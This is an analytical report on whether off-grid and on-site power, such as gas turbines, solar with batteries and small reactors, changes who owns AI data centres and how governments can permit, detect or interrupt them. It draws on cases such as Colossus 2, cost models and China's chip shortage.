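# Whether distributed energy sources affect who can control computing capacity

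## What distributed power is, and what it means to control computing capacity

Distributed power is electricity generated at or near the place that uses it, in units smaller than a conventional central power station. Solar panels with batteries, gas turbines and small nuclear reactors can all supply it. Data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind cloud services and artificial intelligence, have mostly bought their electricity from the public grid. Many developers now want to generate their own. By October 2026 they had announced more than 115 gigawatts of gas plants for American data centres, though only 4.9 gigawatts were running, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

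The change raises two questions about control over computing capacity ("compute"), which people in the field count in chips or in operations per second. The first is whether the cost and availability of distributed power affect who can own a large amount of compute. The second is whether distributed power makes that compute harder for a government or other central authority to regulate through permits, detect, interrupt or stop.

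Two American sites show how access to power affects when a data centre can open. Digital Realty, a company that builds and rents out data centres, applied in 2019 to build one in Santa Clara, California. Some six years later the building was still an empty shell, according to *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025). The city-owned utility could not yet supply the full 48 megawatts and expected to finish upgrading its system in 2028. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since absorbed into SpaceX, bought the Memphis site of its Colossus 2 data centre in March 2025 and had it running by January 2026, according to *Spam и Gun Range* (ServerNews). It was able to move this quickly largely because it brought in dozens of its own gas turbines. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) describes the fights over permits and pollution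 that followed. The regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), did not announce a large grid connection until late November 2026, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026).

Developers call the wait between choosing a site and receiving electricity there "time to power". Much of that wait is for interconnection, in which grid planners study a large new customer, decide what lines and transformers it needs, and approve the connection. A Digital Realty spokesman told Gittelsohn and Ma that three years was about normal in most of the United States; in northern Virginia, some data centres wait as long as seven.

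A plant on the customer's side of the utility meter is "behind the meter". An off-grid, or islanded, site has no electrical connection to the public grid. Press reports often confuse the two, but many sites use both on-site and grid power. The developer Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant at its campus in Abilene, Texas, to supplement a limited utility supply while it waits for more (Saxena, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, 2026). Colossus 2 was probably never fully off-grid either, since TVA had approved more than 100 megawatts for it before its large grid connection (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026).

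### Kilowatts, homes and chips

A kilowatt measures how fast electricity is used, and a kilowatt-hour measures how much is used. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) equates 82 terawatt-hours a year (82 billion kilowatt-hours) with the use of nearly 8 million American homes. That comes to about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year per home, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts.

The H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI computing, draws about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts. Cooling and the rest of the server hardware bring the total to roughly 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is about as much electricity as an American home uses.

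| Power | American homes, on average | H100 chips with servers and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | just under one | just under one |
| 1 megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) | about 850 | about 770 |
| 100 megawatts | about 85,000 | about 77,000 |
| 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) | about 850,000 | about 770,000 |

Other chips differ in speed and power use, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their speed. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is one of the largest sites. It opened with about 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and passed a gigawatt six months later, according to Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers*.

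A small modular reactor (SMR) is a nuclear reactor of up to about 300 megawatts, meant to be built largely in factories. A 300-megawatt SMR could run about 230,000 H100s. A solar farm with the same maximum output could run far fewer, because it produces nothing at night. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. At a capacity factor of 25 per cent, a 300-megawatt solar farm averages 75 megawatts.

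### What "distributed" can mean

People who expect distributed power to loosen control over AI tend to use "distributed" for three separate things: generation off the public grid, computing spread over many small sites, and ownership spread over many independent parties. Anyone arguing from the first to the third has to show both that off-grid generation leads to computing at many small sites and that many sites lead to many independent owners.

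Colossus 2 shows how power generation can move off the grid while everything else stays concentrated. Mississippi regulators have permitted 41 turbines for it with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, according to Skidmore. The turbines are small, averaging about 29 megawatts, but together they amount to a large power station serving a single company's cluster of buildings around Memphis.

One company can likewise own many sites. Digital Realty has more than 300 data centres around the world, and the empty one in Santa Clara shows how much such a company can still depend on a local utility. Independent owners can also share a site. In a colocation centre, a landlord rents out space, power and network connections to companies that bring their own machines, so a dozen rival firms may all lose power if the building's supply fails.

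### Five powers over compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Authorities can detect it, exclude people from it and measure it, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Only detection depends much on electricity, since a large data centre can be detected partly by the power it uses. The other three reasons concern the chips themselves, so changing the power supply does not affect them.

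Sastry and colleagues sort what an authority can do with these properties into visibility, allocation and enforcement. These categories are too broad for a question about power plants, because different bodies hold the powers to own compute, permit it, see it, interrupt it and deny it inputs.

The owners of computing chips decide what runs on them and who may rent them. Most owners are companies, above all the hyperscalers, which are the few firms, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, that run the largest cloud data centres. The owner and the user can be different firms. For example, ServerNews reports that SpaceX rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. Cheap power could in principle let others become owners, but electricity is only a small part of the cost of compute.

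Utilities and governments share the power to permit. A utility can refuse a connection or delay it, local authorities grant planning approval, and environmental regulators license equipment that burns fuel. A developer who builds a gas plant to avoid the utility's queue therefore needs the air regulator's permission instead, though the regulator may act late. In February 2026, environmental and civil rights groups, including the NAACP, gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines at Colossus 2 that they alleged had no permits. Mississippi issued its permit for the 41 turbines afterwards.

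Seeing compute means knowing where it is, how much of it there is and ideally what it is doing. A utility can read its customers' electricity consumption from their meters. National governments could demand the same figures, but Aldern points out that the United States has no federal system that tracks data centres' electricity use. Outsiders have had to rely on satellite images instead. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* describes how researchers at Harvard used them to list 403 hyperscale data centres, whose combined use they estimated at between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours a year. The width of that range roughly reflects how much precision they lost by not having meter readings.

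Anyone who can cut off something the computers need from minute to minute can interrupt computing. For most data centres, that is the utility or the grid operator, which can order or negotiate a curtailment, a cut in a customer's electricity use. Santa Clara has 57 data centres in operation or under construction, and a single city-owned utility serves them. The utility can't cut the power at a site that generates its own, so an authority has to go through the fuel supplier or the courts, or physically enter the site. A site with both grid and on-site power may be harder still to stop. If TVA disconnected Colossus 2, for example, much of the computing could continue as long as enough turbines stayed in place.

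Inputs are the things a data centre must obtain before it can run or grow: chips, transformers, generators and fuel. Their makers can withhold them, and so can the governments of the countries where the makers operate. Withholding inputs is the main way a government can control compute outside its territory, and the United States already does this through export controls on AI chips. Generating equipment looks harder to deny than chips because it has many substitutes, including reused machinery, while there is no comparable supply of used leading AI chips. StateImpact Oklahoma's *Oklahoma City data center campus invests in off-grid power plant* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Scale Datacenters, a two-year-old company in Oklahoma City, told state lawmakers it got round the shortage of new gas equipment by importing generators from decommissioned power plants in Bulgaria. TechRadar's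 *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* reports that Colossus 2 uses generators that a Missouri firm makes out of retired aircraft engines.

Treaty bodies have little control over computing capacity so far. Proposals for an international agreement on AI usually set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rules would apply, and some would give an agency the right to inspect large data centres. Such an agency would first need the power to observe data centres. The nearest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material and so could already inspect part of a data centre with its own reactor because of the fuel.

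### The older argument about energy and political power

In *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* (1976), the American physicist Amory Lovins argued that the design of an energy system affects who holds power. He described two paths for the United States. On the "hard" path, the country would keep building large coal and nuclear stations and send their output over long lines. On the "soft" path, it would waste less energy and meet its remaining needs from renewable sources, each sized for its purpose. Lovins defended the soft path on economic and political grounds. He argued that large stations make people dependent on a distant technical elite they cannot influence, and that a big grid allows a small fault, or a few discontented people, to black out a country. Small plants, in his view, would give their users more control.

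In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular political order from those that are only strongly compatible with one. His clearest example of a requirement is the atomic bomb, which any state, democratic or not, has to keep under a strict chain of command. Solar power was the standard example of compatibility. Its advocates argued that small, understandable plants suit self-governing communities, but did not claim that solar power needs democracy to work.

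Winner doubted that renewable energy was democratic by nature. He thought its social effects would depend on how people arranged the hardware and on the institutions they built around it. He was much more worried about nuclear power, because he thought widespread use of plutonium as fuel would create a standing reason for background checks, surveillance and perhaps emergency powers to prevent theft. Solar panels and small modular reactors both count as distributed power today, but on Winner's account they differ greatly in how much social control they require.

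Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is not about energy, but it bears directly on who owns compute. The machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. Winner found no plot behind the decline in growers, which the machine's price was enough to cause. Costly AI chips could favour large owners in the same way, wherever the electricity comes from.

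4TU.Ethics' *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) compares two later histories of the link between energy and politics. Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* that coal helped to bring about mass democracy in Europe and North America, because miners, railwaymen and dockers could paralyse an economy and so win the vote and the right to strike. They held what this report calls the power to interrupt. British miners still had it in 1972 and 1974, but by the strike of 1984 the government had larger coal stocks, with oil and nuclear plants to fall back on, and the miners lost. Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* provides counterexamples in Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan, which all industrialised on coal without developing that kind of democracy. So coal may have made it possible for workers to gain power, but it did not guarantee it. The British case is probably the closer precedent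 for a data centre with its own power plant, because the miners lost their leverage after the government secured a reserve supply.

A sceptic will say that ownership and law determine who controls computing capacity, and that the generating equipment hardly matters. Recent American legislation supports this view. In 2025 Oklahoma passed a law that lets companies build their own power plants and bypass the utilities, yet Scale Datacenters still had to apply for air permits for its 100-megawatt plant. In 2024 Mississippi exempted a utility's supply contract with Amazon from review by the state's Public Service Commission, according to Cleanview. Legislators' choices, not the technology, explain why the project that makes its own power faces a regulator while the one that buys from a utility avoided a review.

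Winner accepted much of this objection but complained that, taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all. They matter in a limited way to the control of computing capacity. A utility can restrain only customers who need its wires. If a developer does not need them, a government that wants the same control must get it another way. How easily it can do so depends on the energy source. It can restrict the pipeline or deliveries that a gas plant needs, or the licensed fuel that a reactor needs. A solar field with batteries needs no fuel once it is running, so the government would have to act through the land, the owners or the chips.

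## How much electricity counts in the cost of computing, and who owns the chips

Distributed power could bring new owners into computing by making it much cheaper, or by giving bargaining strength to anyone who has electricity while others wait for it. Electricity is too small a part of the cost of computing for cheap power to change much. Delays matter more, because waiting a year for power can cost a data centre's owner more than a doubling of the power price.

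### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

A data centre's owner buys chips and buildings up front and pays for electricity as it goes. To add these up, analysts turn each purchase into a level yearly payment over the asset's life, as if the owner had taken out a loan for it. The cost of a unit of computing is then:

(yearly payment for chips + yearly payment for building and power equipment + yearly electricity bill) ÷ computing delivered in the year

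The yearly payment is the purchase price multiplied by r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where n is the asset's life in years and r is the cost of capital, the annual return that lenders and shareholders expect. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, the multiplier is 0.264 for chips that last five years and 0.131 for a building that lasts fifteen.

The prices below come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which costed a hypothetical 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2025. It estimated about $150 billion for racks of Nvidia servers and $90 billion for construction, or about $15 billion and $9 billion per gigawatt. One gigawatt of data centres running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $530 million at $60 per megawatt-hour (6 cents per kilowatt-hour).

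| | Purchase price | Life | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server racks | $15 billion | 5 years | $3.96 billion | 70% |
| Building and power equipment | $9 billion | 15 years | $1.18 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | – | – | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| Total | $24 billion | | $5.67 billion | 100% |

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of computing by about 9 per cent, and free electricity would lower it by the same amount. Each extra $10 per megawatt-hour adds about 1.5 per cent, whether the power comes from the grid, a turbine, a solar field or a reactor.

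The last step is to divide the cost by the computing delivered. The gigawatt would run about 367,000 chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Nvidia chips of this generation at about 2.5 H100s each, so the total would be about 920,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips were never idle, one H100-equivalent would cost about 70 cents an hour, including 6 or 7 cents for electricity.

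Epoch AI has since built a fuller model of a site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, before cooling, and estimates that it costs about $8.5 billion a year, including maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water. The model uses a higher electricity price, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, but assumes that the equipment averages 71 per cent of its maximum draw and that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to that. Those inputs imply a power bill of about $590 million, or 7 per cent of the total. Electricity's share is larger when the chips last longer. If the owner has to replace them after three years, the yearly total is about $13 billion and electricity is less than 5 per cent of it. If they last seven years, the total is about $7 billion and electricity is a little over 8 per cent.

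In a separate estimate, the investment firm New Street Research puts the yearly depreciation of chips and servers at about seven times the cost of electricity, close to the ratio of 7.5 in the table (cited in Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace).

For a prospective owner, the price of the chips and the cost of capital matter more than the price of power. In the worked example, paying 13 per cent more for racks adds as much cost as paying double for electricity, so a large buyer's discount can easily outweigh a small buyer's cheap power. The cost of capital matters even more. If investors demand a 15 per cent return from a newcomer and 10 per cent from an established company, the newcomer pays about $870 million more a year for the same gigawatt, which is more than it would save if its electricity were free.

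Idle chips are also expensive. If power were available only half the time, the owner would halve the electricity bill but still pay in full for the chips and the building, so each unit of computing would cost 1.9 times as much. Cheap but intermittent power is therefore worth little to a data centre unless something else supplies power the rest of the time.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

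Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost four-fifths of Google's capacity came from chips it designed itself, which make it less dependent on Nvidia than its rivals. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

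Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "ownership" loosely. It may count a data centre's whole capacity as one company's even when outside investors or the site's developer own a share, and some companies have pledged their sites as collateral for loans. The estimates are therefore a better guide to which companies control the machines than to who legally owns them. They also leave out chips smuggled into China.

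The largest users of AI chips often rent them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of them from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Musk's xAI was the exception among the independent AI developers, owning most of the roughly 615,000 H100-equivalents it used.

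Public ownership has shrunk as the machines have become more expensive. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an Epoch AI finding that companies own 80 per cent of AI supercomputers, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Spending plans give little reason to expect a reversal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, around 2 per cent of the country's GDP. Even these companies are running short of their own money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders may therefore gain more say over new sites, but they are unlikely to prefer a small power producer to a company like Microsoft.

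The chips are also concentrated geographically. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large site in operation. American hyperscalers often build abroad, so a country's share of data centres can differ from its companies' share of the chips. The host government can regulate the site, but the company's home government can put pressure on the company that owns it.

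The five hyperscalers' share rose during the two years when power became scarce. This is evidence against the idea that scarce power spreads ownership, but it is not decisive. The figures stop at the end of 2025, and few of the on-site plants that developers have announced were running even in late 2026.

### What a year's wait is worth

The case for the importance of power rests on time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years and applied it to ten countries. The American version is worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one input at a time and recorded how much of that value the owner lost:

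| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| On-site turbines at double the price | $168 million |
| Gas for those turbines at double the price | $20 million |

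Losses from higher electricity prices rise linearly, so the owner could pay about 2.2 times the normal price for the site's whole life and still break even by opening a year earlier. Paying extra for turbines looks even more worthwhile, since even a three-month delay costs slightly more than paying double for them. This largely explains why developers have bought old jet engines and second-hand Bulgarian generators. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for a chip would find customers "whatever the power costs".

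Delay is so expensive because a working AI data centre earns far more than its electricity costs. The modelled site takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Its electricity, at an assumed 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs roughly $50 million a year, or about eight days' revenue. A year's delay still costs much less than a year's revenue, because the owner receives most of the money later and usually doesn't take delivery of the chips until construction is nearly finished. Delay would cost more if chip makers began fixing delivery dates years ahead, because the chips might then sit in a warehouse while the owner waited for power.

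The weakest part of the argument is the assumed revenue. In the model, customers pay $10 an hour for each chip, and the chips are in use 70 per cent of the time. In the worked example above, the same kind of chip costs about $2.50 an hour at that rate of use, before staff, maintenance and taxes. If competition brought the rental price much closer to the cost, opening early would be worth less and cheap electricity would be worth more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. Those who can provide power quickly therefore have the most leverage during a boom.

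The model also ranks countries, largely by how quickly projects start operating. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough midpoints, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI's first 147 megawatts at Abilene took 13 months. The American company Colt bought land in Mumbai and took six years to open a 100-megawatt site there.

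The Emirati site ranks first overall, but it is worth only 3.5 per cent more than the American one. The war between the United States and Iran could easily remove that lead. A six-month delay and higher shipping and insurance costs would put the Emirati site 1.7 per cent behind, and a long war would put it 7.8 per cent behind. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* quotes another study, by Amelia Michael of the research organisation GovAI, which found that the United States keeps structural advantages in building data centres.

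### Owners or landlords

How much the holder of a power supply can charge depends on the customer's alternatives. By the model's estimate, a customer that would otherwise wait a year should give up at most about $540 million of a $10 billion project, and less if it could install its own turbines. The holder can therefore bargain for something like 5 per cent of the project's value, or perhaps 9 per cent if the wait is 18 months. To get the rest, it would have to own the chips, and few power producers can afford them. A plant selling a gigawatt at $60 per megawatt-hour would need 28 years of revenue, before deducting any costs, to pay for the $15 billion of racks it could run.

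Owners of existing power stations may have less leverage than the shortage suggests. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found 23 gas plants in the eastern United States with between 300 and 800 megawatts to spare. One of them, at Rock Springs in Maryland, produced 2 per cent of what it could in a year, because it ran only when local demand peaked. The analysis also cites an estimate by Tyler Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Buyers who accept such terms can get power in many more places.

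Scarce grid power can also strengthen the largest companies. A request to connect 200 megawatts or more can take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build lines for a young company that may go bankrupt before paying for them. Epoch AI suggests this is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on bigger partners to build their data centres. A hyperscaler can offer a utility decades of steady income and a strong credit rating. On-site power may be more useful to a start-up that can't offer these than to a hyperscaler, but the start-up still has to persuade someone to finance the plant as well as the chips.

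Bitcoin miners spent years securing large grid connections in places with cheap electricity, so many could offer an AI company power sooner than a new site could. In 2024 one of them, Core Scientific, announced twelve-year contracts to house chips owned by the cloud company CoreWeave. Core Scientific supplies the buildings and electricity, which gives it some power to interrupt the computing, but CoreWeave decides what the chips do.

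IREN, another bitcoin miner, bought the chips itself. In November 2025 it announced a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing from its site in Childress, Texas, with a fifth paid in advance. IREN legally owns the chips, but Microsoft helped pay for them and has the use of them.

CoreWeave began by mining the cryptocurrency ether and is now one of the larger independent owners of AI chips. It has come closest to the outcome that believers in distributed power hope for, but its prospectus showed that Microsoft provided 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024. It also grew more through early access to Nvidia's chips and heavy borrowing than through any power supply of its own.

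The Gulf states have electricity and capital, so they could pay for chips that a miner couldn't. They still need American permission to import the best chips, which limits how independently they can act.

xAI is the strongest example of on-site power helping a company to own compute, but it also had Musk's access to capital, and it now rents some of its computing capacity to competitors. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1, the first of the Memphis data centres, and Anthropic as its user.

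### China: power without enough chips

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates China the leader in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. If electricity were the main limit on computing capacity, China should be well ahead. American export controls keep Nvidia's most capable chips out of the country, so its data centres give a rough idea of how much computing capacity abundant power can provide when good chips are scarce.

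Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated its size from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that the buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and parked cars indicated that three of the four were running. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Since a 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

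The site's power supply does not limit its size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a figure of 170 megawatts for the equipment now running, assuming that about 76 per cent of the racks are full, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. About a quarter of the space may therefore be empty, which either weak demand or a shortage of chips could explain.

Huawei's sales are stronger evidence of a shortage. By the end of March 2026, the company had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips. Together they amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or about 60 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

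Abundant electricity helps China use less efficient chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Huawei's for the same electricity. A Chinese data centre with the same power as a leading American one would therefore have about 40 per cent of its computing capacity. With enough cheap power, Huawei could make up the difference by running more chips, if it could manufacture enough of them.

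Chinese companies are still planning much larger sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, that already has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and may reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The AI developer DeepSeek plans a site of about a gigawatt in the same area, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028 if Huawei can supply the chips. Imported chips would ease the shortage, but they are expensive. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that filling a 400-megawatt Chinese data centre with Nvidia's H200, an older model than those in the newest American sites, would cost more than $13.8 billion.

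Chinese companies rent some of their computing capacity from foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that they have access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Epoch AI's figure of 5 per cent of the world total implies far fewer, but it covers only chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled ones. The institute expects the foreign cloud part to grow from about 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. So companies in a country with plenty of electricity increasingly rent from whoever has the chips, the reverse of the position that a power shortage creates in the United States.

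The Chinese case is an imperfect test because US export controls, a political decision, caused much of the chip shortage. Without them, China's energy might already have made it a much larger owner of compute. But the same shortage affects other countries that hope to turn spare electricity into computing capacity without American approval. Huawei, the obvious alternative supplier, has shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

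## Running a data centre on solar panels and batteries

Solar panels and batteries are sold in units small enough for a household to buy, so they are a good test of whether distributed power can bring in new owners of compute. But they suit data centres badly, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while a solar field averages only about a quarter of its maximum output, even in a sunny place.

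### From the panels to the chips

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current (DC), and chips run on it, but most data centres use alternating current (AC) because the grid supplies it. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, by Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, models both kinds of site. On an AC site, inverters convert the output of the panels and the battery to AC, and a power supply in each server converts it back to DC. On a DC site, the current stays DC all the way to the servers, though its voltage changes on the way.

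Each conversion needs equipment and wastes some energy. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that an all-DC site produces power 17 per cent more cheaply on average. Vernon (2024) points out in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* that few companies have tried it, partly because DC data centres have no official standards and DC arcs are more dangerous than AC arcs.

During the day, the panels power the data centre and any surplus charges the battery. Once the battery is full, further surplus goes to waste. The battery takes over after sunset. If it runs out before morning, a backup generator has to start or the computers have to slow down. Newkirk and colleagues assume that the battery returns 90 per cent of the energy it takes in, and that the owner replaces it after 13 years, about halfway through the life of the panels.

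### Sizing a site for 100 megawatts

A constant load of 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. At a capacity factor of 25 per cent, 400 megawatts of panels produce that much on an average day. About 800 megawatt-hours can go straight to the servers during eight hours of good sun, and the battery has to deliver the other 1,600. The battery loses a tenth of what it takes in, so the site needs about 30 megawatts of extra panels. That gives 430 megawatts of panels and 1,600 megawatt-hours of storage.

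S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) reaches almost the same ratio for a hypothetical 627-megawatt data centre in West Texas. It uses a higher capacity factor, 28.4 per cent, but assumes that all the solar power passes through a battery that returns 80 per cent of it. Scaled down to 100 megawatts, its design has 431 megawatts of panels and 1,440 megawatt-hours of storage. Vernon allows for 18 hours without sun, which would require 1,800 megawatt-hours of storage.

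The panels take up nearly all the land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500-megawatt site whose panels cover 19.7 square miles, a little less than the area of Manhattan, or about 2,500 acres per 100 megawatts. The batteries need about 15 acres per 100 megawatts and the backup gas generators about 5. A one-gigawatt site would need roughly 25,000 acres, which few landowners can offer as a single plot.

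### Winter and cloudy weeks

These sizes work for an average day, but winter days are shorter and cloud can last for a week. S&P Global acknowledges that its design would not fully power the data centre through several cloudy days in a row, or while snow lay on the panels.

Vernon calculated how many panels a 100-megawatt data centre would need to get through the gloomiest day of a typical year with an 18-hour battery. He then repeated the calculation with diesel generators supplying 1 per cent of the year's electricity.

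| Location | Panels with no generators | Panels with 1% from diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Yuma, Arizona | 1,773 MW | 526 MW |
| Tucson, Arizona | 1,477 MW | 583 MW |
| El Paso, Texas | 3,017 MW | 606 MW |
| San Antonio, Texas | 4,216 MW | 851 MW |

In both Texan cities, supplying the last 1 per cent from sunlight takes five times as many panels, and most of their output would go to waste for the rest of the year. These figures are probably too low, since Vernon used a single year of weather and says a longer record would give worse results.

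Costs start to climb well before the last 1 per cent. Volts reports calculations by the energy researchers at Ember for Las Vegas, the sunniest large city in the United States. Solar panels and batteries there could supply 60 per cent of a constant demand for $65 per megawatt-hour, or 98 per cent for $104. These are average costs, and each extra megawatt-hour supplied in going from 60 to 98 per cent costs about $165.

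A bigger battery is a poor way to cover the winter shortfall in solar power because it would sit full for most of the year. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes making hydrogen in summer, storing it in underground salt caverns and turning it back into electricity in winter. The paper estimates that this would save a one-gigawatt data centre $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone, or about $125 per megawatt-hour. But a small owner cannot buy a hydrogen plant with its own salt cavern piece by piece, as they can with solar panels and batteries.

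A gas or diesel generator solves the same problem more simply. It costs little to build compared with thousands of acres of extra panels, and it burns fuel only when the battery is empty. An authority could cut off the generator's fuel, but the site would lose much less electricity than a gas-powered one. A site that gets 90 per cent of its electricity from the sun would lose about a tenth of its yearly supply if its gas stopped, mostly in winter.

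### What the power costs

Reinhardt credits a December 2024 white paper, *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, with popularising off-grid solar for AI. Five people from three companies wrote it, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). Paces, which makes software for finding energy sites, searched the American Southwest for land near gas pipelines. Scale Microgrids, a developer, calculated the costs. Staff at the payments company Stripe conceived the project and helped with the modelling.

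Their model simulated a site for every hour of the year, switching on gas generators whenever the panels and battery fell short. They compared the cost of many combinations of panels, batteries and generators. In an interview with Heatmap, Zeke Hausfather of Stripe estimated that such a site would have power at least 99 per cent of the time. That allows up to 88 hours without power a year. Data centres that serve customers have traditionally aimed for 99.999 per cent, which allows about five minutes.

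The team found enough suitable land for 1,200 gigawatts of data centres, and 95 per cent of the parcels were privately owned. A developer could therefore usually deal with private landowners instead of a government. If the generators burned diesel, the data centre wouldn't need a pipeline and could be built almost anywhere sunny.

The white paper's costs are now almost two years old. The table sets them beside Ember's calculations and S&P Global's estimates of March 2026.

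| Estimate | Power supply | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2024 | Large off-grid gas turbines | $86 |
| White paper, 2024 | 44% solar, the rest gas | $93 |
| White paper, 2024 | 90% solar, the rest gas | $109 |
| Ember, Las Vegas | Solar and batteries meeting 60% of demand | $65 |
| Ember, Las Vegas | Solar and batteries meeting 98% of demand | $104 |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Combined-cycle gas plant | $61 |
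| S&P Global, 2026 | Solar and batteries only | $130 |

Batteries have become much cheaper. Vernon's 2024 estimate used $350 per kilowatt-hour of storage, while S&P Global's price works out at about $210. Ember did its calculations after a year in which battery prices fell by 40 per cent. These estimates show no similar fall in the cost of American solar farms. Vernon used $1,000 per kilowatt and called it conservative, while S&P Global uses $1,118 for a project opening in 2028.

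S&P Global finds a wider gap between solar and gas than the white paper does, largely because it compares solar with a combined-cycle plant. Such a plant uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbine to drive a second, steam turbine, so it burns less fuel than a gas turbine alone would for the same output. S&P Global also leaves out tax credits and any saving from using solar power directly during the day, both of which would help solar.

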